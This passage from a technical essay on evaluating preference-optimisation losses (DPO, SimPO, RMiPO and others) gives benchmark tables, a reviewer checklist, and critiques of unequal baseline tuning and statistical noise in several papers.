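| Programming | 34.0 | 34.6 | 35.0 | 36.2 | 34.1 | 35.3 | −0.9 (−5.5 to 3.7) | Apparent tie, unresolved |
| Mathematics | 45.0 | 46.2 | 45.1 | 49.3 | 42.6 | 45.2 | −4.1 (−5.9 to −2.3) | Loss |

Most papers would report this as one win, three ties and one loss. The programming result is weaker than the other two ties because HumanEval has only 164 problems, too few to rule out a loss of 5 points. In chat, SimPO+SFT also leads SimPO by 2.7 points and DPO by 4.1, and we can suppose those intervals exclude zero and the leads hold in both families. The chat part of the claim therefore passes, but the whole claim fails because of the loss in mathematics.

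The results support this wording:

> On Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B trained on UltraFeedback, SimPO+SFT scored 3.2 points higher than equally tuned DPO+SFT on two chat tests and 4.1 points lower on GSM8K.

These results don't support the claim that SimPO+SFT aligns 7–8B models better than DPO, or that it improves chat without weakening other abilities. The second claim would probably have appeared in a paper whose only baseline was plain DPO, because SimPO+SFT scores 4.1 points higher than plain DPO in chat and differs by at most 1.1 points on everything else. The loss in mathematics appears only in the comparison with DPO+SFT, the baseline that papers most often omit.

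The paper should publish all 170 runs, including the failed ones, and every final model's result on every question. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of how to select data for online DPO, is a good example. It releases its code, judge prompts and the configuration files for the whole grid of models, datasets, judges and seeds, and it reports the mean and variance over several seeds.

### Ten questions for a reviewer

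| Question | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|
| Do the tests cover the claim? | The title promises "alignment" but the tables contain only chat win rates |
| How good was the starting model? | The first row of the results table is DPO |
| Does the DPO baseline include everything the new loss borrows? | The new loss has an NLL term and no DPO baseline does |
| Could imitation explain the gain? | A stronger model wrote the chosen answers and there is no SFT-on-chosen row |
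| Did the researchers run the baselines themselves? | Baseline scores match an older paper's to the decimal |
| Did every method get the same search? | The new method has a tuning range and the baselines have "recommended settings" |
| Which data decided the settings and checkpoints? | The paper names no validation set, or selects and reports on the same benchmark |
| Is the lead larger than the noise? | Bold type marks a lead of 0.3 points and there are no error bars |
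| Could length, format or the judge explain the lead? | The paper uses one judge and doesn't report answer lengths |
| What got worse? | The paper reports only an average or an average rank outside its main test |

The third question is not much to ask, since *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* already treats DPO+SFT as a natural baseline.

Unequal searches are easy to find, even in careful work. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) adds a small perturbation of the output layer to DPO training, with a new setting, ρ, that controls its size. Luo and colleagues tried three values of ρ but kept plain DPO at its recommended settings. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Reddit TL;DR, plain DPO won 34.78% of comparisons with the human-preferred summaries. The paper reports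 the scores for all three values of ρ (33.97%, 36.57% and 29.93%), which lets readers see that two of them did worse than plain DPO.

Yoon and colleagues' comparison has a similar imbalance. ConfPO, which applies SimPO only to the tokens that the model finds relatively unlikely, uses its own values of β and γ, while the SimPO baseline keeps its published ones. But the paper also includes an excellent control, which trains on the same number of tokens chosen at random. On Mistral 7B, choosing tokens at random lowered the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 28.9 to 23.3, below SimPO's 27.1, so ConfPO's gain can't come simply from using fewer tokens.

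### The list applied to a paper from 2026

Liao and colleagues, whose run times the cost estimate used, propose a loss called RMiPO. It is SimPO with a margin γ that changes from pair to pair. The size of the margin depends on how much the prompt raises the probability of each answer:

$$\text{PMI}(y\mid x)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y)}$$

A pair gets a small margin if this value is much larger for the chosen answer than for the rejected one, and the maximum margin if it is equal or smaller.

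The paper does a lot well. It compares RMiPO with ten other methods on two model families, starting from both an SFT model and an instruction-tuned model in each family. It includes the starting models' chat scores, six tests beyond chat, an ablation, and measurements of time and memory. It also reports that MT-Bench barely separates the methods, and its code is public.

The RMiPO paper's abstract claims "consistently superior performance over existing methods". These are the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores for RMiPO and its closest rivals. SimPER is a loss with no hyperparameters of its own, and ε-DPO adjusts β for each pair.

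| Starting model | DPO | ε-DPO | SimPER | RMiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B after SFT | 15.1 | 22.0 | 22.4 | 22.3 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.8 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 38.1 |
| Llama 3 8B after SFT | 18.2 | 26.0 | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3 | 46.4 | 48.5 | 49.1 |

RMiPO leads DPO by 7 to 11 points, far more than the choice of test questions could explain. Its lead over SimPER is at most 0.6 points, which is less than the standard error of a single score on 805 prompts (about 1.5 to 1.8 points), so on this evidence the two methods are level.

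The baselines raise a second doubt. Liao and colleagues say that they tuned each one extensively within its recommended range. But for Mistral 7B after SFT, their scores for DPO (15.1), CPO (9.8) and SimPO (21.5) exactly match those in the 2024 SimPO paper. New training runs are unlikely to reproduce three scores to the decimal, so these probably come from the older paper or its released models. If so, the new method's large lead over DPO may partly reflect differences in tuning. To support their claim to beat existing methods in general, Liao and colleagues also need a DPO+SFT baseline, which they don't include.

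The ablation gives mixed support to the idea that all three components work together. With one of them removed, the model scored higher on two of the six tests, rising from 29.01 to 29.73 on BBH (hard reasoning tasks) and from 3.50 to 4.18 on GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The claimed saving of more than 15% in training time holds against DPO but not against SimPO, which took 6.17 hours compared with RMiPO's 6.75.

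These results support the claim that RMiPO scores well above the published DPO results on AlpacaEval 2, matches SimPER, and trains faster than DPO.
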